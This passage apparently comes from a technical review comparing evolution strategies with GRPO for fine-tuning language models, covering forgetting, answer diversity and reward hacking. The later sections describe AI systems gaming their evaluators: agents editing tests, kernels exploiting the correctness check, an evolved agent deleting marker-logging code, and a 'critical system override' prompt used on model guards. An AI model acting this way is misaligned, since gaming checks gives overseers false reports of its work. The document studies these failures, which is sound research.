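|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
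| IFEval | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

The pattern reverses on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, but this is much weaker evidence. The ES gain amounts to 12 of IFEval's 541 prompts and the GRPO loss to 7, while the fall on MMLU was measured on more than 14,000 questions. ES also changed the model's output probabilities more than GRPO did on tasks the model wasn't currently being trained on. For example, training on mathematics shifted the BoolQ answers by a KL divergence of 0.23 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO.

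Ba and colleagues argue that moving the weights a long way doesn't by itself cause forgetting, and that overfitting to a small training set better explains the earlier findings. They trained three models on GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems, and tested them on five other tasks. ES changed average single-answer accuracy on those tasks by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points, even though it moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did.

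The experiment by Ba and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because it differed from the earlier ones in more than the number of examples. They used half the learning rate of Abdi and colleagues and, at 64 problems per update, fewer than half as many updates. By the drift formula, a typical weight moved a third as far. The ES run on the largest model is also a poor test of forgetting, because the model's accuracy on GSM8K itself fell from 91.8% to 91.0%.

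In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 200 Countdown problems in each run and changed only the population size. With a population of 30, average accuracy on six other tasks fell by 5.2 points. With 128 it fell by 0.6 points, and with 256 it rose by 0.3. Countdown accuracy improved by 45 to 49 points in every case.

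The table compares the experiments by how far the formula predicts that a typical weight will drift, which is α·√(T/N).

| Experiment | Training examples | Updates | α | N | Drift per weight | Change in other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoy and colleagues | 200 for each of four tasks | 400 | 0.00075 | 30 | 0.0027 | −3.7 points (MMLU) |
| Abdi and colleagues | 200 | 500 | 0.0005 | 30 | 0.0020 | about −10% (HellaSwag) |
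| Schweighofer and colleagues | 200 | 500 | 0.0005 | 30 | 0.0020 | −5.2 points (six tasks) |
| The same | 200 | 500 | 0.0005 | 128 | 0.0010 | −0.6 points |
| The same | 200 | 500 | 0.0005 | 256 | 0.0007 | +0.3 points |
| Ba and colleagues | 7,473 | 234 | 0.00025 | 32 | 0.0007 | −0.5 to +1.4 points (five tasks) |

The data fit drift better than overfitting as an explanation for the forgetting. Forgetting was small wherever the predicted drift was 0.001 or less, whether the model had 200 training examples or 7,473. Overfitting doesn't explain why more copies help when the 200 examples stay the same. Hoy and colleagues also found no sign of overfitting in their single-task runs, and models trained with GRPO on equally small sets kept their general knowledge.

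The question remains open because results varied widely between runs. With 30 copies, the average change had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs, nearly as large as the change itself. Schweighofer and colleagues also work at Cognizant AI Lab, which developed this version of ES and has an interest in showing that its side effects are avoidable.

"Forgetting" may be the wrong word for some of the losses, since in one of their runs HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates and returned to its original level by update 500. A random walk can return to where it started, but it can't be relied on to do so. GRPO also caused considerable losses on other tasks, above all GSM8K, when Schweighofer and colleagues trained the model on ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction. Over all their combinations of model and task, the median change was −2.5 points for ES with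 30 copies and +0.3 for GRPO.

Raising the population from 30 to 256 takes more than eight times as much computation. Schweighofer and colleagues propose a remedy that needs less computation, called anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly back towards the starting model after every update. One version pulls them back by 0.5% of their distance from the starting model. With a population of 30, it reduced the average loss on other tasks from 5.2 points to 1.0, but it also lowered the Countdown score by 1.5 points and added 1–2% to the running time.

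ES still left the weights more than ten times as far from their starting values as GRPO did, but it changed the output probabilities on other tasks by about the same amount. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of damage. On Countdown, GRPO changed the output probabilities much more than ES did. The same happened in a conciseness task discussed later.

### Why policy gradients narrow a model's answers

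Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible actions:

H = −Σ_a p_a·log p_a,

where p_a is the probability of action a. It is zero if the policy always does the same thing. Entropy tends to fall during policy-gradient training, and researchers speak of entropy collapse when it falls so far that the model keeps giving nearly the same answer.

Suppose a model has three approaches to a problem. It uses approach A 60% of the time, B 5% and C 35%. A and B are correct, and C fails. The average score is 0.65, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.35 and C has an advantage of −0.65. If each approach has its own adjustable weight, the average policy-gradient update to that weight is proportional to the approach's probability times its advantage, which is +0.21 for A, +0.018 for B and −0.23 for C.

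The update improves the model, but it also makes A more likely relative to B, even though both are equally correct. A gets a larger update only because the model samples it more often. With a step size of 1, the odds of A against B rise from 12:1 to about 14.5:1, and the next update starts from those odds.

Ba and colleagues cite a formula for this effect. For a policy with a separate weight for each action, a small update with step size η changes the entropy by about

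ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log p_a, p_a·A_a).

When the actions the model already prefers also tend to have positive advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The covariance in the example is about 0.06. The formula is only a guide for language models, because they share their weights between all their tokens.

While training Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, Ba and colleagues tracked its entropy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Entropy dropped substantially under GRPO and changed little under ES.

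Part of this contrast may come from decoding. In that experiment the ES copies always chose the most likely token, so a copy scored the same whether it gave that token a probability of 60% or 99%. Raising the probability further helped ES only if it made the choice less likely to change when noise was added to the weights. GRPO sampled its tokens, so every increase in the probability of a correct response raised its expected score.

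### One attempt or many

Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@K for large K depends mostly on how many problems the model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If training cuts that 10% to zero, sampling more answers doesn't help. Pass@K matters most when a program can check the answers, because the user can then discard the wrong ones.

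The table gives the scores from Ba and colleagues' equal-computation comparison. Scores for the three models trained on GSM8K are averages over GSM8K and five other tasks. Scores for the fourth model, which was trained on harder mathematics, are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Before training | 41.0 | 75.4 | 80.2 |
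| | GRPO | 42.9 | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| | ES | 41.5 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 44.1 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| | GRPO | 47.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| | ES | 45.9 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 60.1 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| | GRPO | 61.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| | ES | 59.6 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Before training | 47.7 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| | GRPO | 52.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 |
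| | ES | 49.9 | 75.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO has the highest Pass@1 for every model, and ES has the highest Pass@16 and Pass@32. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task for the first three models, the GRPO-trained model scored below the starting model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32, compared with 5 for ES. Many of these differences are only a few tenths of a point, but they are mostly in the same direction.

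In the harder setting, GRPO did not fall below the starting model on average. ES sampled its tokens there instead of always taking the most likely one, and it still beat GRPO at 16 and 32 attempts, so decoding doesn't fully explain the difference between them. However, this comparison is less controlled because the GRPO model came from another team.

A high Pass@K can also come from guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that picks at random would score over 99.9% on Pass@32. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 21% on Pass@1, which is worse than random, and 94% on Pass@32. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that entropy has a related problem, because it rises just as much when a model spreads its probability over different wrong answers as over different correct ones. They add that Pass@32 doesn't directly measure whether a model uses different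 strategies.

ES still has a modest advantage after accounting for this objection. Without the two multiple-choice tests, it leads GRPO on average Pass@32 by 1.1, 2.7 and 1.2 points for the first three models. Majority voting provides another check because it uses the model's most frequent answer, so scattered guesses don't help. With 32 votes, ES leads GRPO by 0.2 to 1.0 points for three of the four models in the table and trails by 0.6 points for Llama.

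*Beyond the Best Guess*, which appeared in the same month, found the same pattern in Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, GRPO scored higher with one attempt, the two methods were typically about even with two, and ES led by a growing margin with more. For harder mathematics, the team compared its ES models with published models that other researchers had trained with policy gradients. At 32 billion weights, ES was clearly ahead on only one of three benchmarks.

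ES might preserve the starting model's range of answers simply by learning less. To test this, the Cognizant team counted the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B newly solved after training and those it no longer solved. For the policy-gradient model, they used the one Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO.

| Benchmark | Gained, ES | Lost, ES | Gained, Dr. GRPO | Lost, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
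| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva Math | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

ES gained more problems than Dr. GRPO and lost fewer, which is hard to explain if ES had only learned less. On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, the Dr. GRPO model gave almost the same wrong answer every time. The ES model's wrong answers varied more, which gives extra attempts a better chance of succeeding.

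Neither paper shows that policy gradients must narrow a model this much. Both used GRPO with equal upper and lower clipping limits, without the higher upper limit that many developers now use to protect rare tokens. Fu and colleagues instead added a bonus to GRPO for spreading probability over correct responses only. This raised average single-answer accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, though the Pass@32 results on individual benchmarks were mixed. None of these experiments compared ES with a policy-gradient method designed to preserve variety.

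### Does variety in the population explain it?

Ba and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why ES might improve Pass@K. Noise in the weights gives the copies different chances of solving a given problem. Suppose one copy solves it 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. One attempt from each succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91%. Two attempts from a single model with the same average success rate of 50% succeed with probability 75%. In general, if copy i succeeds with probability p_i and the average is p̄, then

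1 − Π_i(1 − p_i) ≥ 1 − (1 − p̄)^N,

with equality only when all the copies are equally likely to succeed.

This is a fact about the population, but training ends with one model. To connect them, Ba and colleagues imagine a mixture that uses each copy in proportion to a weight that rises with its training score. The mixture beats the plain average of the copies on a problem only if the copies with larger weights are also more likely to solve that problem. The updated model must then reproduce the mixture's success rates closely enough. They prove that its Pass@K is higher than before the update if

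m_K > K·√(δ/2),

where m_K is the mixture's lead in Pass@K over the model before the update, and δ is the average KL divergence between the mixture's chances of success and failure and the updated model's.

The condition is hard to meet when K is large. If the mixture leads by 2 points at K = 32, δ must be below about 0.0000008, which requires the two success rates to agree to within about 0.06 percentage points on a typical problem. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so ES may improve Pass@K without meeting it. The proof doesn't show that real updates meet the condition, and it compares ES with the model before the update, not with GRPO, so the measured results are better evidence than the theory.

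### Training with one method and then the other

Since GRPO does better with one attempt and ES with many, Ba and colleagues also tried using each method for half of the updates, in both orders, while keeping the total the same. The best result came from ES followed by GRPO on the harder mathematics. That model scored 52.3 on Pass@1, against 52.9 for GRPO alone, and had the highest Pass@32 of any method, at 79.2. These scores are averages over four benchmarks, two of which have only 30 questions each. Most of the improvement in Pass@32 came from one of those two, where the combined model solved three more problems than GRPO alone.

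On Llama-3.2-3B, the same order scored below GRPO alone on Pass@1, Pass@16 and Pass@32. With the reverse order, that model scored 46.6 on Pass@1 and 78.5 on Pass@32, both between the results of GRPO and ES. In the experiments so far, combining the methods sometimes gives a better trade-off, but neither order does so reliably.

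## Why whole-trajectory scores invite specification gaming

The comparisons so far equate a high score with success, which is wrong when a coding agent passes its tests by editing them. This is specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. Policy gradients and evolutionary search both produce it, because they reinforce whatever scored well and have no other information about what the designer wanted.

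### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_true(π) be the average result of policy π by the standard the designer really cares about, and let J_proxy(π) be its average score in training. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

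Training that moves from π to π′ raises the score and makes the policy worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three equally. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom still omits the kitchen, but a set of rooms with a higher score is never worse for the owner than a set with a lower one.

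That second score stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Its average score is 0.9, and its average value to the owner is 1.9. Always cleaning only the attic raises the score to 1 but cuts the value to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, as they do in policy-gradient training, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or gives them all the same score. This holds even among only the policies that score close to the maximum.

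The definition is so strict that a dishwashing score counts as hackable, because a robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly. No robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score doesn't guarantee hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition also needs a threshold for performance on the true objective. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives one such definition: the proxy must correlate with the true objective under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. For a language model, the natural reference is the model before training.

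However, averages can hide gaming. Suppose a coding agent fixed 20% of bugs before training, and after training it fixes 40% and edits the tests to pass on another 30%. It fixes more bugs than its reference policy, but three in seven of its passes come from edited tests. Studies of language models therefore usually count individual trajectories that score well but fail by the designer's standard.

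### Mistakes, surprises and wrong goals

A plain mistake is a failed attempt at the task. If the agent misreads the bug report and the tests fail, the score is correct. A faulty repair that happens to pass is harder to classify. The first such pass may be an accident, but the score rewards it, so training can make it a habit. This can happen without the agent intending to game the score, and the formal definition of specification gaming doesn't mention intent.

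A surprising solution is legitimate if it also does well by the true standard. Mathematicians had spent many months looking for 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, but had found only 110. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Anyone can check the points, so it doesn't matter how strange the search program was.

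An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, so the networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating, and ignored the objects. The score was correct for every choice, but the simpler rule scored as well as the intended one on the training tasks. Randomising the order solved the problem without any change to the score.

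Researchers draw this line in different places. Lehman and colleagues count the food experiment as a misspecified score, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking.

### How training turns a shortcut into a habit

A whole-trajectory score gives the same number to many different behaviours. Wang and colleagues describe this as compression, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. The learning algorithm then reinforces both equally.

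In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight responses passed. Suppose that one of them repaired the bug and the other edited the tests.

| Response | Advantage with the recorded scores | Advantage if editing the tests scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Edited tests | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Each of the six failures | −0.58 | −0.38 |

GRPO makes every token of the test-editing response more probable, when it should make them less probable.

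The original GRPO can favour a short exploit over an honest solution, because it divides each response's contribution by its length. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks that take hours, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. If both passed, each token of the exploit would get an update 2 to 20 times as large as each token of the honest work.

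The same thing happens under ES. If eight perturbed copies of the model each try this bug with the same results, the two passing copies both have a z-score of +1.73, and the update moves the weights equally towards both. In practice each copy answers many problems. A copy that repairs 30 of 100 bugs scores the same as one that repairs 20 and edits the tests for 10, and lower than one that repairs 20 and edits the tests for 15. Of these three copies, ES moves the weights most strongly towards the third, which edits the tests for the most bugs.

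Whether training favours editing the tests or repairing the bug depends largely on how often the agent does each. As in the earlier example of a model with three approaches to a problem, a policy gradient gives the larger update to the more common of two equally rewarded approaches. If the model edits the tests in 15% of its attempts and repairs the bug in 5%, training therefore widens the gap. Training would favour repairs if they were more common than test edits.

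Gaming should therefore be most common on tasks where honest success is rare. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found this pattern in leading coding models. On easy problems, models rarely tried to get the answer without working it out, and more models tended to try as problems got harder. The study looked for tasks that models solve only some of the time. Developers also want these tasks for training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical scores, so efficient training may concentrate on tasks that encourage gaming.

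Longer episodes offer more chances to find a shortcut. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing one, an agent would find at least one in 3% of 30-step episodes and 63% of 1,000-step episodes. Real steps aren't independent, but tests of language models show a similar trend. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models used tools to carry out chains of linked tasks. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The increase was steeper for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason. Length wasn't the only cause, because the fifth task was the first in which an agent couldn't check its own output.

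### Falling creatures and weightless aircraft

Researchers in digital evolution encountered specification gaming long before language models. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures, scoring each by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, converting their height into speed, rather than walking or moving like snakes as he had hoped. Some somersaulted to travel further. Sims corrected the problem by giving each creature time to settle before he measured its speed.

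In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low mechanical stress. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force puts no stress on the aircraft or pilot, so these solutions got perfect scores.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, is the closest early parallel to the coding agent. In one experiment it had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment the score measured how closely a program's output matched a set of answer files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received perfect scores.

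Lehman and colleagues selected their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often gaming happens. But it shows that gaming requires neither a language model nor an understanding of the scorer. Perturbing a network's weights can also lead to gaming, as when ES exploited a bug in the Atari game Q*bert. Agents can also game per-step rewards. One boat-racing agent learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of following the course.

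### Evolved programs that fool their evaluators

When a language model writes the mutations, the search can target the evaluator much more precisely. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that writes GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, which outside analysts could not confirm. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

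KernelBench, a standard benchmark for this work, had a weakness of this kind. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that it ran the correct reference program before the candidate, so a candidate could retrieve the reference program's results. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes one way to do this. The candidate requests memory for its output, receives a block that still contains the correct answer, and leaves some of it untouched.

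Sakana later measured the effect of such flaws by running a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times without the tasks known to be flawed. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement therefore came from the flawed tasks, where some kernels that exploited the flaws had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

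Reinforcement learning led to similar tricks on the same kind of problem. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists programs that called the original operation instead of replacing it, ran a new kernel and ignored its result, or put the new code in a branch that never executed.

Researchers wanted the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves a coding agent's own code, to stop the agent from writing text that looked like a tool's output without running the tool. The program inserted special markers whenever a tool ran, and the scorer treated markers in the model's own text as a sign of imitation. One evolved agent scored highly by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, which left the scorer with no markers to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* reports that such gaming was more frequent when the system could see the checking functions.

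AlphaEvolve found weaknesses in mathematical verifiers too. Some verifiers checked a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, only at separate points, so they could miss violations in between. In a guessing game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that was instructed not to reveal it. The search found questions that made the model include the function in its reply, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could do this. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" answers stopped this exploit.

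In another game, a program had to find a $110 prize by questioning language models that played truthful and lying guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy that earned only $83 on average, because the guards often misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search reached the full $110 only with a message announcing a "critical system override" that required the guard to tell the truth.

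*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how common specification gaming is across thousands of runs with three leading models. The visible score improved without any improvement on held-out tasks in 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as cheating, so they are best read as upper limits.

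More selection doesn't always lead to more gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) evolved agents by selecting on a numerical grade, then tested them on 38 kernel-writing problems from outside the selection benchmark. Later agents in the lineage gamed these problems less often than earlier agents did, although the experiment doesn't identify which changes caused the decline.

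### Rates in current language models

In 2025 the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gamed the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Other researchers found coding agents searching a repository's history for the published solutions to SWE-bench problems. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) reports explicit gaming by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.

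Results from 2026 vary greatly with the model and the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found hacking rates near zero for some production models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play series of text games containing a detectable loophole. Two never used it. The other three often needed several games to find it, but after using it once, they almost always did so again. Their weights didn't change during the series, so a memory of earlier success can be enough to establish the habit.

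*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining and grouping separately, and the hidden tests used both in one query. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, whichever search strategy controlled it. One agent that was asked to write a compiler wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

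Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that builds two features honestly but fails to make them work together has made a mistake. Stronger models may have had smaller gaps because they make fewer such mistakes. The memorising compiler is clearly gaming the tests, but the overall gap measures how far the visible tests overstate quality, whatever the reason.

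### Effects on wider behaviour

Learning to game programming tasks is more serious if it leads to misaligned behaviour well beyond them, as it did in a late 2025 Anthropic study. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks with exploitable scoring. In the main runs, they kept only questions that were difficult for the model to solve honestly, which sped up the learning of exploits but wasn't necessary for it. At several points in training, they tested the model with simple questions, a scenario that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, and a realistic programming job in which it could sabotage the code.

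Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task, then applies it elsewhere. But a model can do some gaming without becoming more broadly misaligned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had intermediate exploit rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* but showed no misalignment in any of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's experiment shows that learning to exploit training tasks can lead to broader misalignment, but not how much gaming is needed for this to happen.

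### When learning from other tasks suppresses a shortcut

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning increases gaming or only preserves what the starting model already did. Theory predicts that it preserves gaming in the idealised case with a KL penalty, because the best policy keeps the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows why real training departs from this prediction in both directions. A network uses the same weights for every task, so what it learns about a shortcut on one task affects how it uses that shortcut on others.

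Suppose a model faces ten tasks, passes half of its attempts on each, and is equally likely to try a certain shortcut on all of them. The shortcut works on three tasks. There it has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and on the other seven it has an advantage of −0.5. If learning transfers equally between tasks, the total push is 3 × 0.5 − 7 × 0.5 = −2, so the model uses the shortcut less, even where it works. With a pass rate of 20%, the total is 3 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.2 = +1, and the model uses it more. In general, with N tasks, a share u on which the shortcut works and an average pass rate V, the push is

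N·(u − V).

Training therefore amplifies the shortcut if it works on a larger share of tasks than the model currently passes. As the model improves, V rises, so training can encourage a shortcut early and suppress it later.

Li and colleagues tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 weights that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The scorer always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question, and the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each question had a different accepted wrong answer, but the share ended at 16% when all 64 questions had the same one.

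That last increase was within experimental error, but it was clear under GRPO with groups of eight. The share fell by 10 points when each question accepted a different error and rose by 66 points when all the questions accepted the same one. When the researchers gave every question its own copy of the network, so that learning couldn't transfer between them, the number of questions sharing an error no longer mattered.

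A strong KL penalty wasn't a reliable defence. When the errors were unique, it also prevented the helpful suppression, and accuracy was 82% instead of 98%.

Editing the test file works on almost any programming task, so this account predicts that training will amplify it, while agents should exploit a gap in one project's tests less. Li and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why earlier studies disagree. They haven't tested it on a large language model, and their small model learned the wrong answers from examples they had planted in its earlier training. Whether training amplified an error also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates with the Adam optimiser, training amplified even the errors that were accepted on only one question.

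### Can designers simply fix the score?

Each exploit depends on a particular defect, and fixing the defect often works. Sims's creatures eventually evolved real locomotion, and GenProg produced genuine repairs after changes to its scores or to what its programs were allowed to do. A designer needs only a score whose remaining loopholes the search won't find, not the perfect score that Skalse and colleagues describe.

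A flawed score is easiest to fix when someone can see the problem and there are few other ways to exploit the score. A creature falling over is obvious on a screen, and a 100-fold speed-up looks suspicious. Even then, the first fix may not be enough. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by the height of their centre of gravity, and some grew into motionless towers. He then scored them by the height of the block that had started lowest. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and tipped over, which swung the foot into the air and improved their score nearly tenfold without a jump.

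Extra tests can fail if candidates behave differently under testing. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing. When he made the inputs match normal conditions, the organisms performed the tasks that sped up reproduction only some of the time, so some passed the test. He succeeded only when he tracked reproduction in the real environment.

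Designers of kernel benchmarks now combine several defences. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* isolates the reference program's output and inspects the model's code before compiling it, rejecting programs that alter the timer or use existing software to do the work. It also tells the model not to cheat, but doesn't rely on this instruction to prevent cheating.

Long tasks are harder to protect against specification gaming because the agent has more time and more places to look for exploits. *SWE-Marathon* lists answer files left in the package, build scripts, and compilers that the agent can overwrite, and it reports several exploit attempts that took more than 30 steps. Figures from Zhao and colleagues also show that test suites tend not to grow with the programs they check.

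| Programs in *SpecBench* | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The possible interactions between features grow faster still. For each tenfold increase in program size, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 points at the 90th percentile of runs, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Adding more tests of individual features wouldn't necessarily close this gap. A larger search budget didn't close it, and sometimes made the worst cases worse.

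Careful design can still protect a long task from gaming. *SWE-Marathon* audited 20 tasks and found that agents tried at least once to game 15 of them, but no exploit earned a reward. Training is a harsher test than a benchmark, because agents make far more attempts and any that succeed are reinforced. An exploit that works once in 100,000 episodes would probably never appear in a benchmark, but it would appear about 53 times in a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

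Designers also need to know which defects to repair first, and they can't tell just by counting errors. Li and colleagues started from a scorer that accepted two wrong answers to each question, one shared by all questions and one unique to each. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the shared error and 90.9% when they removed the same number of unique errors. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points. The training score stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching only that number would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

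## Whether evolution games the score less than policy gradients

Developers can't find every defect in a score, so an optimiser that exploited fewer of them would be useful. Qiu and colleagues describe ES as "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than gradient-based methods, but their direct evidence is one small experiment. There is better evidence that some kinds of gaming become rarer when training favours flat regions of weight space, where small changes to the weights barely affect the score. Policy gradients can favour flat regions too, and flatness gives little protection against exploits that keep working when the weights change.

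### The argument for ES

The argument of Qiu and colleagues has three premises:

1. Exploits occupy narrow regions of weight space, so a small change to the weights usually breaks them.
2. ES maximises the average score of many noisy copies, so it needs good scores across a neighbourhood of weights.
3. Policy-gradient training samples every token separately, which gives it many chances to stumble on a single action that exploits the score.

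ES favors weights whose noisy copies have a high average score, even if some of the copies score badly. Suppose one set of weights solves the task as intended and scores 0.8, as do its noisy copies. Another set exploits a bug and scores 1, but only 40% of its noisy copies still exploit the bug, and the rest score 0.3. Those copies average 0.58, so ES favors the first set. If 80% of the copies kept the exploit, they would average 0.86, and ES would favor the exploit.

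Qiu and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, which they describe as optimising a single solution. But a policy gradient also maximises an average, over sampled actions, so an exploit that fails whenever one token changes should score badly under it too. However, the policy can make the exploit's tokens nearly certain, so that they rarely change, whereas the noise in ES stays at a fixed size σ.

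The claim that ES is less likely to find exploits by chance depends on how its copies choose their tokens. In this version of ES, they always pick the most likely one. If a nonsense token has a probability of 0.1%, GRPO will sample it about once in a thousand tries and reinforce it if the trajectory scores well. An ES copy will produce that token only if the noise added to its weights makes it the most likely one. ES would lose this protection if its copies sampled their tokens.

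Sampling each action separately also rarely finds exploits that take several unusual steps. If an exploit needs ten steps and the model takes each with a probability of 10%, it finds the exploit on average once in 10 billion episodes. Noise in the weights lasts for the whole episode, so it could make one copy of the model more likely to take all ten steps.

### Short answers and nonsense

Qiu and colleagues tested their claim by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The score for a response was

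R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|,

measured in characters. It ignored whether the response was right. There were only two training prompts. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The test used eight other prompts, such as a question about the capital of France, with 20 responses to each. Every setting had four runs of 1,000 updates, and both methods generated 30 responses per prompt in each update.

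GRPO with a KL weight of 0 or 0.01 sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. ES never did, even without a KL penalty. The scores in the table are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 means a difference of 2,000 characters. The averages leave out the models that gamed the score.

| Method | Score | KL divergence from the starting model | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, KL weight 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | sometimes |
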